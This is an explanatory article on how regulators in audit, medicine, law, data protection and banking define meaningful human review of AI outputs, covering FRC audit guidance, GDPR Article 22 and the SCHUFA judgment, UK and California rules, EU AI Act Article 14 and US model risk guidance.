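# How regulators in finance, medicine and law define meaningful human review of AI

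## What it means to require a human reviewer

Auditors, banks, doctors and lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that other people depend on, and their regulators expect a person, often called the "human in the loop", to take some part in it. This person's duties vary by field. In some settings, a professional has to check every output. In others, it is enough that experts tested the software before anyone used it, or that a named professional is accountable for the result.

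Auditors often read the minutes of a company's board meetings to find out where its accounts might be wrong. Suppose a large language model condenses 300 pages of minutes into four, and a manager on the audit team has to sign off the summary. The manager could read the four pages and judge whether they make sense. That might catch a contradiction between the first page and the third, but not a lawsuit that the model left out, because nothing in the summary would reveal the omission. To find the lawsuit, the manager would have to go back to the minutes, as the auditor does in a similar example in *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom. The manager could also sign without reading anything, because the tool has made no mistakes all year, and the signature on the file would look the same in all three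 cases.

### Five different requirements

A regulator that wants human review of the summary might mean any of the following:

- a person or firm is accountable, and so answers for the result whether or not they looked at it;
- a person approves, and nothing goes ahead until they do;
- a person examines the output before anyone relies on it;
- a person could examine the reasoning, because the software comes with enough information about how it reached its answer;
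- someone has tested the system beforehand, on other cases.

Someone can be accountable for work that nobody has checked. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC's announcement of its guidance, stresses that the human auditor is always accountable and that the guidance does not change this. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* adds that the audit firm and the engagement partner, the senior auditor in charge of an audit, keep full responsibility for audit quality. A partner who never opened the summary of the minutes is therefore as accountable for the audit as one who read all 300 pages. Accountability gives the partner a good reason to have somebody check, but it does not determine who checks or what they compare.

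When two people share the work, the person who approves an output may not be the one who examined it. A trainee compares the summary with the minutes line by line and finds two errors. The manager, who has not seen the minutes, approves the corrected version. In a less careful team, nobody checks the summary against the minutes. Approval is the easier requirement to document, because a firm can prove it with a name and a time in a log, while proving that the person read anything is much harder.

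The FRC's own website has an example of AI output that nobody examined. An AI tool converted the factsheet from a PDF into a web page. Above the text, the FRC warns that no human has verified the conversion and refers readers to the PDF for the official version, which leaves them to check the text themselves.

Whether a person *could* examine the reasoning matters most in American law on medical software. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that makes recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device. One condition is that the software's purpose includes letting clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, explains this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The condition concerns the software's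 purpose and the information that comes with it, so the software does not become a device just because a doctor follows one recommendation without opening the explanation. Another doctor might examine the patient and compare the software's diagnosis with their own, but never learn how the software arrived at it.

Testing happens before the case at hand arises. Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, people with the right expertise validate a model, generally before its first use, and compare its outputs with what later happened. They can do all of this without looking at any particular customer's loan application. The FRC describes a similar arrangement in audit. In its hypothetical example, a firm tests a tool that picks out contracts with a higher risk of misstated revenue. The firm's auditors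 then consider whether the result fits what they know of the company, but they do not have to review the classification of each contract.

A test can show how often a tool goes wrong on a certain kind of case. If a tool produced 98 sound summaries out of 100 in testing, some audit team will eventually receive an unsound one, and they won't be able to identify it from the test result.

Regulators let checks on a tool replace some of the review of its outputs, and vice versa. The FRC accepts that less extensive review may be appropriate where a tool performs consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. In its earlier *AI in audit* (2025), the FRC reasoned that a firm may need to document less about a language model if auditors use it to research a company's environment and check all of its outputs against the sources it cites. The auditor remains accountable in both cases.

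### Automation bias

A person who does examine the output may still miss its errors because of automation bias, which the FDA defines as the "propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to.

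Both errors can happen with the board minutes. If the summary describes a dispute as settled when the board had only discussed an offer, and the auditor copies this into the audit file, that is an error of commission. If the summary leaves out a missed loan payment and the auditor never asks about the company's debts, that is an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to catch by reading the summary closely, because the missing information isn't there to check. Citations also help less with them, because the auditor can follow a citation to a sentence in the minutes, but a sentence the model left out has no citation.

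The FDA says automation bias increases when a situation calls for urgent action, because the user cannot adequately consider other information. If a regulator requires reviewers to examine an AI's output but doesn't specify how much time they must have, they may therefore do little more than approve it. The size of this effect among working professionals has to be measured by experiment.

### AI agents, and the difference between review and oversight

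Unlike the summarising tool, which does one job and stops, an AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and chooses some of those steps itself. Asked to test a company's revenue figure, an agent might search for the contracts, decide which ones to read, match them with payments, draft a conclusion and request permission to email the client about a missing invoice. A reviewer who sees only the conclusion misses the steps that led to it. If the agent misunderstood the goal at the start, its conclusion may answer the wrong question even if it carried out every later step competently.

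For this reason the FRC distinguishes review, which means examining the final output, from oversight, which takes place while the agent is still working. In oversight, a person looks at the agent's intermediate outputs, authorises it to continue or to take a certain action, or chooses what it should do next. This happens at control points, defined moments when the agent must stop for a person. A firm might place one when a draft list of contracts is ready, before the agent contacts somebody outside the firm, or after a fixed amount of time.

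The two words sometimes have other meanings. When the Federal Reserve and other agencies write that a bank's more important models warrant more rigorous oversight, they mean the bank's overall management of those models, not a person watching them run.

The FRC defines a human in the loop as someone who "directs, authorises or reviews" what the system does while it runs, which covers both activities. Someone who authorises without examining anything therefore meets the definition. The FRC does not assume that such a person makes the work safer. It lists people's decisions at control points among the possible causes of deficient output, for example where the auditor does not understand the task, lacks some technical knowledge or shows automation bias. To make review effective, it wants reviewers who are competent to identify deficiencies and who apply professional scepticism, the auditor's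 habit of questioning evidence.

### Who the regulators are and what they can enforce

Regulators describe the human reviewer's role in texts that differ in legal force. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. A binding rule comes from a court or agency with the legal power to make it, and those who break it can face penalties. A professional standard describes how members of a profession should do their work, and binds them where a law or a regulator requires them to follow it. Guidance gives the view of a regulator or professional body on how to comply, and departing from it does not in itself break the law.

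| Field | Body | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Financial Reporting Council (FRC), UK | UK standards on auditing and on firms' quality management |
| Audit | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), US | Its own standards for auditors of listed companies |
| Banking | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), US | Banking law, including action against unsafe or unsound practices |
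| Banking | Prudential Regulation Authority in the UK; European Central Bank and national supervisors in the EU; authorities such as those of Singapore and Hong Kong | The banking law and rules of each jurisdiction |
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), US | The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| Medical devices | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), UK; national authorities in the EU | UK device regulations; the EU Medical Device Regulation |
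| Legal practice | State disciplinary authorities, US | The conduct rules of each state |
| Legal practice | American Bar Association (ABA), US | Nothing: its model rules and opinions are advisory |
| Legal practice | Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), England and Wales | Its standards and regulations for solicitors and their firms |
| Legal practice | Courts | Procedural rules and their own orders, against lawyers who appear before them |

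In UK audit, the detail about human review is in 2026 guidance that the FRC describes as the first on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator. The FRC had explained a year earlier that it assesses firms only against the auditing and quality-management standards, so a firm that ignored the guidance but met those standards would have broken no requirement.

American auditors have less guidance. CalCPA, a professional body for accountants in California, writes that older standards still largely govern AI tools in audit. In November 2025 Christina Ho, then a member of the PCAOB, said that the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear principles for responsible use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported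 that by May 2026 dozens of letters had urged the board to put AI near the top of its agenda. The law firm King & Spalding summarised the message of PCAOB speakers as a "human-in-the-lead" model in which accountability is non-negotiable. The phrase makes clear that a human is in charge, but it doesn't specify which checks an auditor must do, such as whether to reread the minutes.

The Federal Reserve and the two other American bank regulators state plainly that non-compliance with their guidance on model risk "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC sent the same guidance to the chief executives of all national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, but the agencies still expect each bank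 to decide on suitable controls for them.

For medical software, the condition about the clinician is in the statute, so the FDA cannot waive it through guidance. The FDA's guidance explains how to satisfy the condition, but the agency notes that "should" in the guidance marks a recommendation and that a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law.

In United States legal practice, writing rules is separate from enforcing them. The ABA drafts model conduct rules, which bind no one until a state adopts them, as Gonzaga Law's *Legal Ethics Research* explains. The ABA's main opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, does not bind lawyers either, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. In Washington state, the supreme court adopts the binding rules, and the bar association answers questions about them in opinions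 that are only advisory, according to its *Advisory Opinions*.

The phrase "state bar" can also mislead, because only some state bars have a role in disciplining lawyers. The New York State Bar Association (2026) is a voluntary association that neither licenses nor disciplines lawyers, and it directs complaints to committees of the state's appellate courts. The State Bar of Arizona does handle charges against lawyers, and it dismisses them if the conduct did not violate the applicable rules, which include the state supreme court's rules of professional conduct, according to its page *What can't the State Bar investigate?*. To know whether a bar's statement on checking AI output is binding, a lawyer has to find out which kind of body issued it and whether it is a rule or an opinion.

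## Token and meaningful involvement in decisions about individuals

The idea that a person's part in a decision must be "meaningful" comes from data protection law, which governs how organisations use information about people. That law applies across professions, so a bank that scores loan applicants must comply with it as well as with banking rules.

The European Union has regulated automated decisions since Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which member states put into national law in different ways. Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic came close to a general prohibition. The UK's Data Protection Act 1998 only let people object in writing, according to Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision-making under the GDPR*.

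### Article 22 of the GDPR and the European guidelines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Data Protection Directive in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

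A decision may fall outside Article 22 if a person takes part before it is made. Human review after a complaint is a safeguard, but the original decision remains automated.

The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in its guidelines on automated decisions that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". It gave the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. To count, the involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The person needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

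Each condition excludes a different kind of reviewer. A clerk who understands credit risk but isn't allowed to depart from the score lacks authority. A manager who is allowed to depart from the score but can't tell when it is wrong lacks competence. An expert with full authority who sees only the score has no other data to compare it with. In the Working Party's example of a decision that is not solely automated, a person reviews the software's recommendation and considers other factors before deciding.

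The guidelines are not law, but the authorities that enforce the GDPR wrote them, and national regulators repeat them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), adds that human participation has to be active and not just symbolic. The Working Party also wanted companies, when they assess the risks of their data processing, to record how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage.

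It is less clear how much influence a person must have over the decision. The Working Party's draft contrasted a loan that a person decides using an automatically produced profile with a loan that an algorithm decides without meaningful human input. Privacy International's *Submission on profiling guidance* (2017) welcomed the ban on fabricated involvement but asked for a stronger distinction between the two kinds of decision. Many lenders fall between the two because a person formally decides but the profile nearly always determines the answer.

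### When the credit score is itself the decision

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in that group have.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ appealed to the administrative court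 in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could already be an automated decision. The Court reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The GDPR does not define "decision". According to one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a decision "may include a measure". The term is therefore broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay.
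3. SCHUFA produces the score by profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the process as automated.
4. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly, although SCHUFA itself lends nothing.
5. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing it is thus an automated decision in its own right.

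The Court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would deprive the applicant of a right the GDPR is supposed to give her. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, because it would have made no decision. The lender could not explain it either, because lenders generally don't have that information. Under the Court's reading, Article 22 prohibits the scoring unless one of its exceptions applies.

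The judgment depends heavily on the fourth step, the German court's factual finding about how lenders use scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court of Justice relied on this finding. The Court of Justice did not define "strongly", so it is unclear whether a lender that departs from one score in ten would be covered. It also left the German court to decide whether German credit-scoring law authorises the practice.

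The Court also did not examine the work of any bank employee. It asked whether *SCHUFA's* calculation was automated, and nobody disputed that it was. An employee who confirms the score at the bank therefore doesn't protect the credit agency from Article 22, but the judgment sets no standard for how carefully that employee must work. The argument about missing information is also much weaker when a bank calculates its own scores, because the bank then holds the information and makes the decision. The main question is then whether the bank's employee is meaningfully involved.

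### The UK test since February 2026

UK law now contains the words "meaningful human involvement", which do not appear in Article 22 of the GDPR. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, under the original title *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare human involvement meaningful or not meaningful in particular kinds of case.

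According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Act's new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. A UK lender may now let software alone refuse an application, provided the lender informs the applicant and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information.

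The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the test in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year, with a statutory code of practice to follow. Under the draft, the person involved should:

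- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The reviewer must act before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work before a person applies for a loan, for example. By the same logic, a bank cannot rely on having validated its scoring model. Entering the applicant's data does not count either.

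The ICO illustrates the difference with two cases. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager is meaningfully involved because they review the data before deciding to issue a warning. In the other, a bank's software profiles customers and raises their credit limits in real time, and nobody looks at an individual case unless the customer complains. The bank's decision is solely automated, even though a person may review it later.

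Organisations often overestimate how much their staff are involved. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers that the regulator questioned about automated recruitment tools thought the tools only supported decisions made by people, but the evidence they provided suggested otherwise. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all of the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although the same manager may be meaningfully involved in choosing among the green candidates.

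The ICO does not estimate how common this is, but it cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. People who openly automate rejections are in a different position from those who believe a person is deciding, but both need to apply the safeguards.

### California's definition

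California has put the reviewer's tasks into a binding regulation. The CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), from the state's privacy agency, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it when it uses the technology's output "to make a decision without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer to do three things:

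- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- "review and analyze the output", together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second condition concerns what the reviewer actually does, so even a qualified reviewer with full authority doesn't meet it if they do no analysis. The third condition requires the authority to change a decision based on that analysis. A reviewer who could change a decision only for an unrelated reason, such as a missing signature, would not meet it.

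The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) was broader than the final version because it also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decision-making. That could have included tools whose users genuinely decide for themselves, which the final definition leaves out. When people commented on the threshold for human involvement, the agency replied that its criteria already made the threshold clear.

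A business whose human involvement does not meet the definition must notify people before using the technology for a significant decision, and must let them opt out and obtain information about its use. Significant decisions include providing or denying lending services, according to The WBK Firm's *State Regulatory Developments*. The regulations have been in force since January 2026, but these duties begin on 1 January 2027. The duties will not apply to every loan, because the underlying California statute exempts personal information that lenders handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law.

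### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, including the tools available to the reviewer. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Its duties fall mainly on the company that develops the system (the "provider") rather than the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current text and shows no change to Article 14.

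Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

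Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand the system.** They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A lender's staff might need to know, for example, that a model performs worse for self-employed applicants. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to cover accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups.
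- **Stay aware of automation bias.** They must be able to keep this bias in mind, particularly when the system gives recommendations for a person's decision.
- **Interpret the output.** They must be able to read it correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available. A score of 540 is of little use to an officer who doesn't know whether it reflects missed payments or a short credit history.
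- **Override it.** They must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output.
- **Stop it.** They must be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The Act calls all of these actions oversight, including the decision to disregard a finished output, which the UK audit regulator would class as review. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to make these actions possible, but doesn't require anybody to perform them for each output. Only paragraph 5 requires a check of each case. It covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems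 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud. This covers a bank's own scoring model as well as a credit agency's, but not a model that scores only companies. The list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device.

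None of these systems has to comply with Article 14 yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which came into force in July, postponed the high-risk duties. Leaseurope, the trade federation for European leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products such as medical devices. The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply.

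### A loan officer who has never changed a score

Suppose a lender's software scores each loan application and recommends granting or refusing it. A loan officer accepts 200 of these recommendations a day and has never changed one. Even in an eight-hour day without breaks, the officer has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each application. If one recommendation in a thousand should have been changed, the officer would have seen one about every five working days.

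This record is suspicious but not conclusive. None of the definitions sets a minimum number of changed decisions, and the software might handle only simple applications that any competent officer would decide the same way. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes an ICO post from the same year, which said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system's outputs and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed them". The lender would therefore need other evidence, such as a log of the documents the officer opened and notes of the reasons for each decision.

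The European guidelines and the ICO expect a reviewer to consider the relevant data, and California requires the reviewer to analyse any other relevant information. A lender's officer who sees only a score and a button does neither, so the lender's decisions are solely automated under all three.

Even if a loan officer can open the full file and has written permission to depart from the score, the lender's targets may still affect whether the review is meaningful. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system. An officer who must finish 200 cases a day and justify to a manager every departure from the score, but not every agreement with it, has less authority than the job description suggests.

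The officer might also read the borderline files carefully but refuse the lowest-scoring applicants based on the score alone. This resembles the ICO's example of the hiring manager, so the quick refusals would count as solely automated in the UK even if the borderline decisions did not. The result would probably be the same under California's definition, which requires the reviewer to analyse the information for the particular decision.

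An officer who reads every file, records reasons and still always agrees is harder to classify. Both the Working Party and the ICO refer to an actual effect on the outcome, and this officer cannot point to one. But requiring the officer to reject a few sound results to prove their involvement would make the decisions worse. A more sensible test is whether the officer would have changed a result if the file had contained a reason to, which the officer's notes can help to show.

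If an outside agency in the EU supplies the scores, the officer's record also matters to that agency. Outcomes that always match the score closely resemble the pattern the Wiesbaden court found, so the agency's scoring could be an automated decision too. The Court of Justice did not consider a lender whose staff independently reach the same outcomes as the score.

For an officer who only presses the button, the consequences differ more than the definitions do:

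| Rules | What follows for the lender | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | It may not decide this way unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents, and safeguards must be in place | Now |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | It generally may decide this way, but must inform applicants and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Now |
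| California regulations | It must give notice before use, and rights to opt out and obtain information, where the loan is within the statute | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing follows from the officer's conduct alone if the system lets the officer understand, override and stop it | From 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act is relevant to such an officer. Article 14 mentions automation bias and covers foreseeable misuse, so a provider that expects lenders to process 200 cases a day has reason to design its system for inattentive reviewers. The lender would have to show under Article 26 that it gave the job to someone with enough competence, training and authority.

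A UK lender could also remove the officer from routine cases, acknowledge that the software decides, and have its staff handle applicants' challenges. The ICO gives employers this choice in recruitment. In the EU, the lender would first need to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22. A lender that keeps the officer and allows 20 minutes for each file will have a much better case that the involvement is meaningful, but experiments would be needed to show whether the officer then catches more of the software's errors.

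## Banking: challenge to the model and review of its decisions

Bank supervisors mostly ask whether the model behind a decision is sound, whereas the test under data protection law is whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision about a particular applicant. The Federal Reserve and the two other American agencies define model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". A bank may suffer serious losses if its model underestimates how many borrowers will default, because it may lend to thousands of them on the wrong terms. When the model wrongly refuses one creditworthy person, the bank loses the profit on one loan, and that person bears most of the harm.

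A fault in a model affects every similar application, so correcting the model once can improve thousands of decisions. A person who corrects only a single refusal leaves the fault in place for the next applicant.

### What the American guidance covers

The agencies issued their current guidance on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for bank examiners on credit-scoring models.

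Under the new guidance, a model is a complex method that turns data into numerical estimates and rests on theories from statistics, economics or finance. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. It also excludes generative and agentic AI.

A scoring system that gives an applicant a 7% chance of default is therefore a model, but a rule that refuses everyone under 18 is not, and the guidance does not call for validating it. A rule that refuses anyone with two missed payments in the past year is harder to classify. If the bank chose two payments after a statistical study of past defaults, the rule may count as a model. Lenders often apply such rules before calculating a score, so a bank that validates only the score may leave the cause of many refusals unexamined.

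The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may also find it relevant if it uses many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its earlier guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

Under the agencies' non-binding guidance, how closely a bank scrutinizes a model depends on the model's inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk rises with complexity and the number of assumptions, and materiality depends on the model's purpose and how much business it affects. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than identify it and watch for changes that would make it material. A model that decides most of a bank's consumer loans would need far more scrutiny.

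### Validation, monitoring and effective challenge

Validation assesses whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. Validators of a credit model first examine its conceptual soundness, including its assumptions and the data its developers selected. They might ask, for example, whether data from a period of low unemployment can predict defaults in a recession. If they cannot evaluate the theory behind the model directly, which is common with machine learning, they can measure which inputs drive the results or compare the model with others.

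They then carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the bank lent to 1,000 people with an estimated default risk of 5% each, about 50 of them should default. If 90 do, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

Monitoring continues between validations to check whether the model still works after a change in the bank's products, customers, data or market. The agencies do not set an interval for monitoring or validation. SR 11-7 had called for a review of each model at least once a year, but under SR 26-2 the timing depends on the model and its use. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the bank may use the model before validation, provided it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and applies suitable controls, such as restrictions on its use.

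Regulators expect a bank to validate a model it buys, even if the seller withholds the code, data or method. The lenders in the SCHUFA case were in a similar position, since they received scores without the logic behind them. A bank in this position can still compare the scores with its borrowers' later repayments.

The people who do this work must provide what the agencies call effective challenge. The Federal Reserve used the same term in 2011, but the wording has changed:

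| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who challenges | "objective, informed parties" | "objective experts" |
| What they do | Identify the model's limitations and produce appropriate changes | Evaluate model risk and effect appropriate changes |
| When | The definition does not specify | Throughout the model's life, from development to monitoring |
| What they need | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to effect change |

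The main difference is that SR 26-2 makes independence a condition in itself, whereas SR 11-7 treated separation from the model's developers as one source of good incentives, along with pay and corporate culture. SR 26-2 mentions incentives only as a possible conflict of interest, for example between the people who develop models and those who validate them. Pay was an explicit part of the 2011 test, so a validator whose bonus depended on the number of models approved would have failed it. Under the 2026 wording, a bank would have to recognise that the bonus threatens the validator's objectivity.

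Independence does not require a separate department. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A small team could therefore have one analyst challenge a model that another built.

Effective challenge has also become less prominent. In 2011 it was "a guiding principle throughout the guidance", and in 2026 it is one of several features of sound practice. Both versions still require influence, so if the head of lending ignores an expert's excellent report, the expert has not provided effective challenge.

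These conditions resemble those for meaningful human involvement, which also requires competence and the authority to change something. But a validator has authority over the model, and can have the bank recalibrate its scores without knowing who was refused a loan. A loan officer can grant a refused applicant a loan but usually can't alter the model.

SR 26-2 comes closest to addressing individual decisions in its advice to people who use a model's output. The agencies say these people benefit from understanding the output's limitations and supplementing it with other analysis and information. A loan officer does this by reading an applicant's file alongside the score, but the guidance does not call for it on every application.

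### Singapore and Hong Kong

Some supervisors outside the United States address human involvement more directly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The MAS lets firms tailor their approach to their own risks, according to *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026).

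The guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. "Oversight" here means oversight by a firm's board and senior management. Human oversight of a particular AI system was one of the life-cycle controls in the November 2025 draft, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, so firms would have until October 2028 to arrange it.

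In that summary, the MAS asks for "appropriate human oversight" and lets each firm scale its controls to the risk. It does not list decisions that a person must make. A firm has to consider at least the AI's impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance on AI for the final decision also affects how explainable the system should be. A bank could therefore let software refuse small loans by itself while staff monitor the results, but it would have to be better able to explain those refusals than if an officer made the decision. The draft also called for an independent review before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

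The draft was more specific about the weaknesses of human reviewers. According to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), human oversight under the draft should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and firms should document people's interventions. A bank that gave one officer 200 cases a day would struggle to show that it had considered fatigue.

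The new guidelines supplement the principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency that the MAS published in 2018. Under those principles, firms should give customers a way to appeal AI-driven decisions that affect them and to request a review. A Singaporean bank therefore needs someone who can reconsider individual credit refusals, even if it otherwise only monitors the model.

In 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority sent the chief executives of the banks it authorises a circular on customer-facing generative AI, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The circular extends principles from 2019 on big data and AI. It calls for a human in the loop during the early stage of such use and a way for customers to opt out, according to a summary that the law firm Timothy Loh LLP generated with its own AI tool.

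The person's task in this early stage is to keep control of the decision and make sure the AI's output is accurate and not misleading. If a chatbot drafts answers about mortgage fees and an employee checks them before customers see them, the employee needs access to the actual fees and the power to correct the drafts. The bank can also count the corrections. If employees correct 80 of the first 1,000 answers and 3 of the next 1,000, the bank has evidence that it could move from checking each answer to monitoring. But those three errors might be serious, so the bank can't conclude from the rate alone that the early stage is over.

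### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, takes an approach close to the American one. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA expects independent validation with effective challenge, and a named senior manager responsible for managing the bank's model risk. It does not expect a person to read each decision. Its definition of a model is broader than the American one because the output may be qualitative, so it could include software that labels a borrower "high risk" without giving a number.

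The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, applies its general rules to AI and has not written separate ones. Its Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to monitor the outcomes that retail customers receive. Its complaints rules require firms to investigate complaints competently, diligently and impartially. A lender can therefore monitor a credit model's results across all its customers, but it must investigate the individual case when someone complains. Only rerunning the model on the same data is unlikely to meet that standard, because it would repeat any error in the data.

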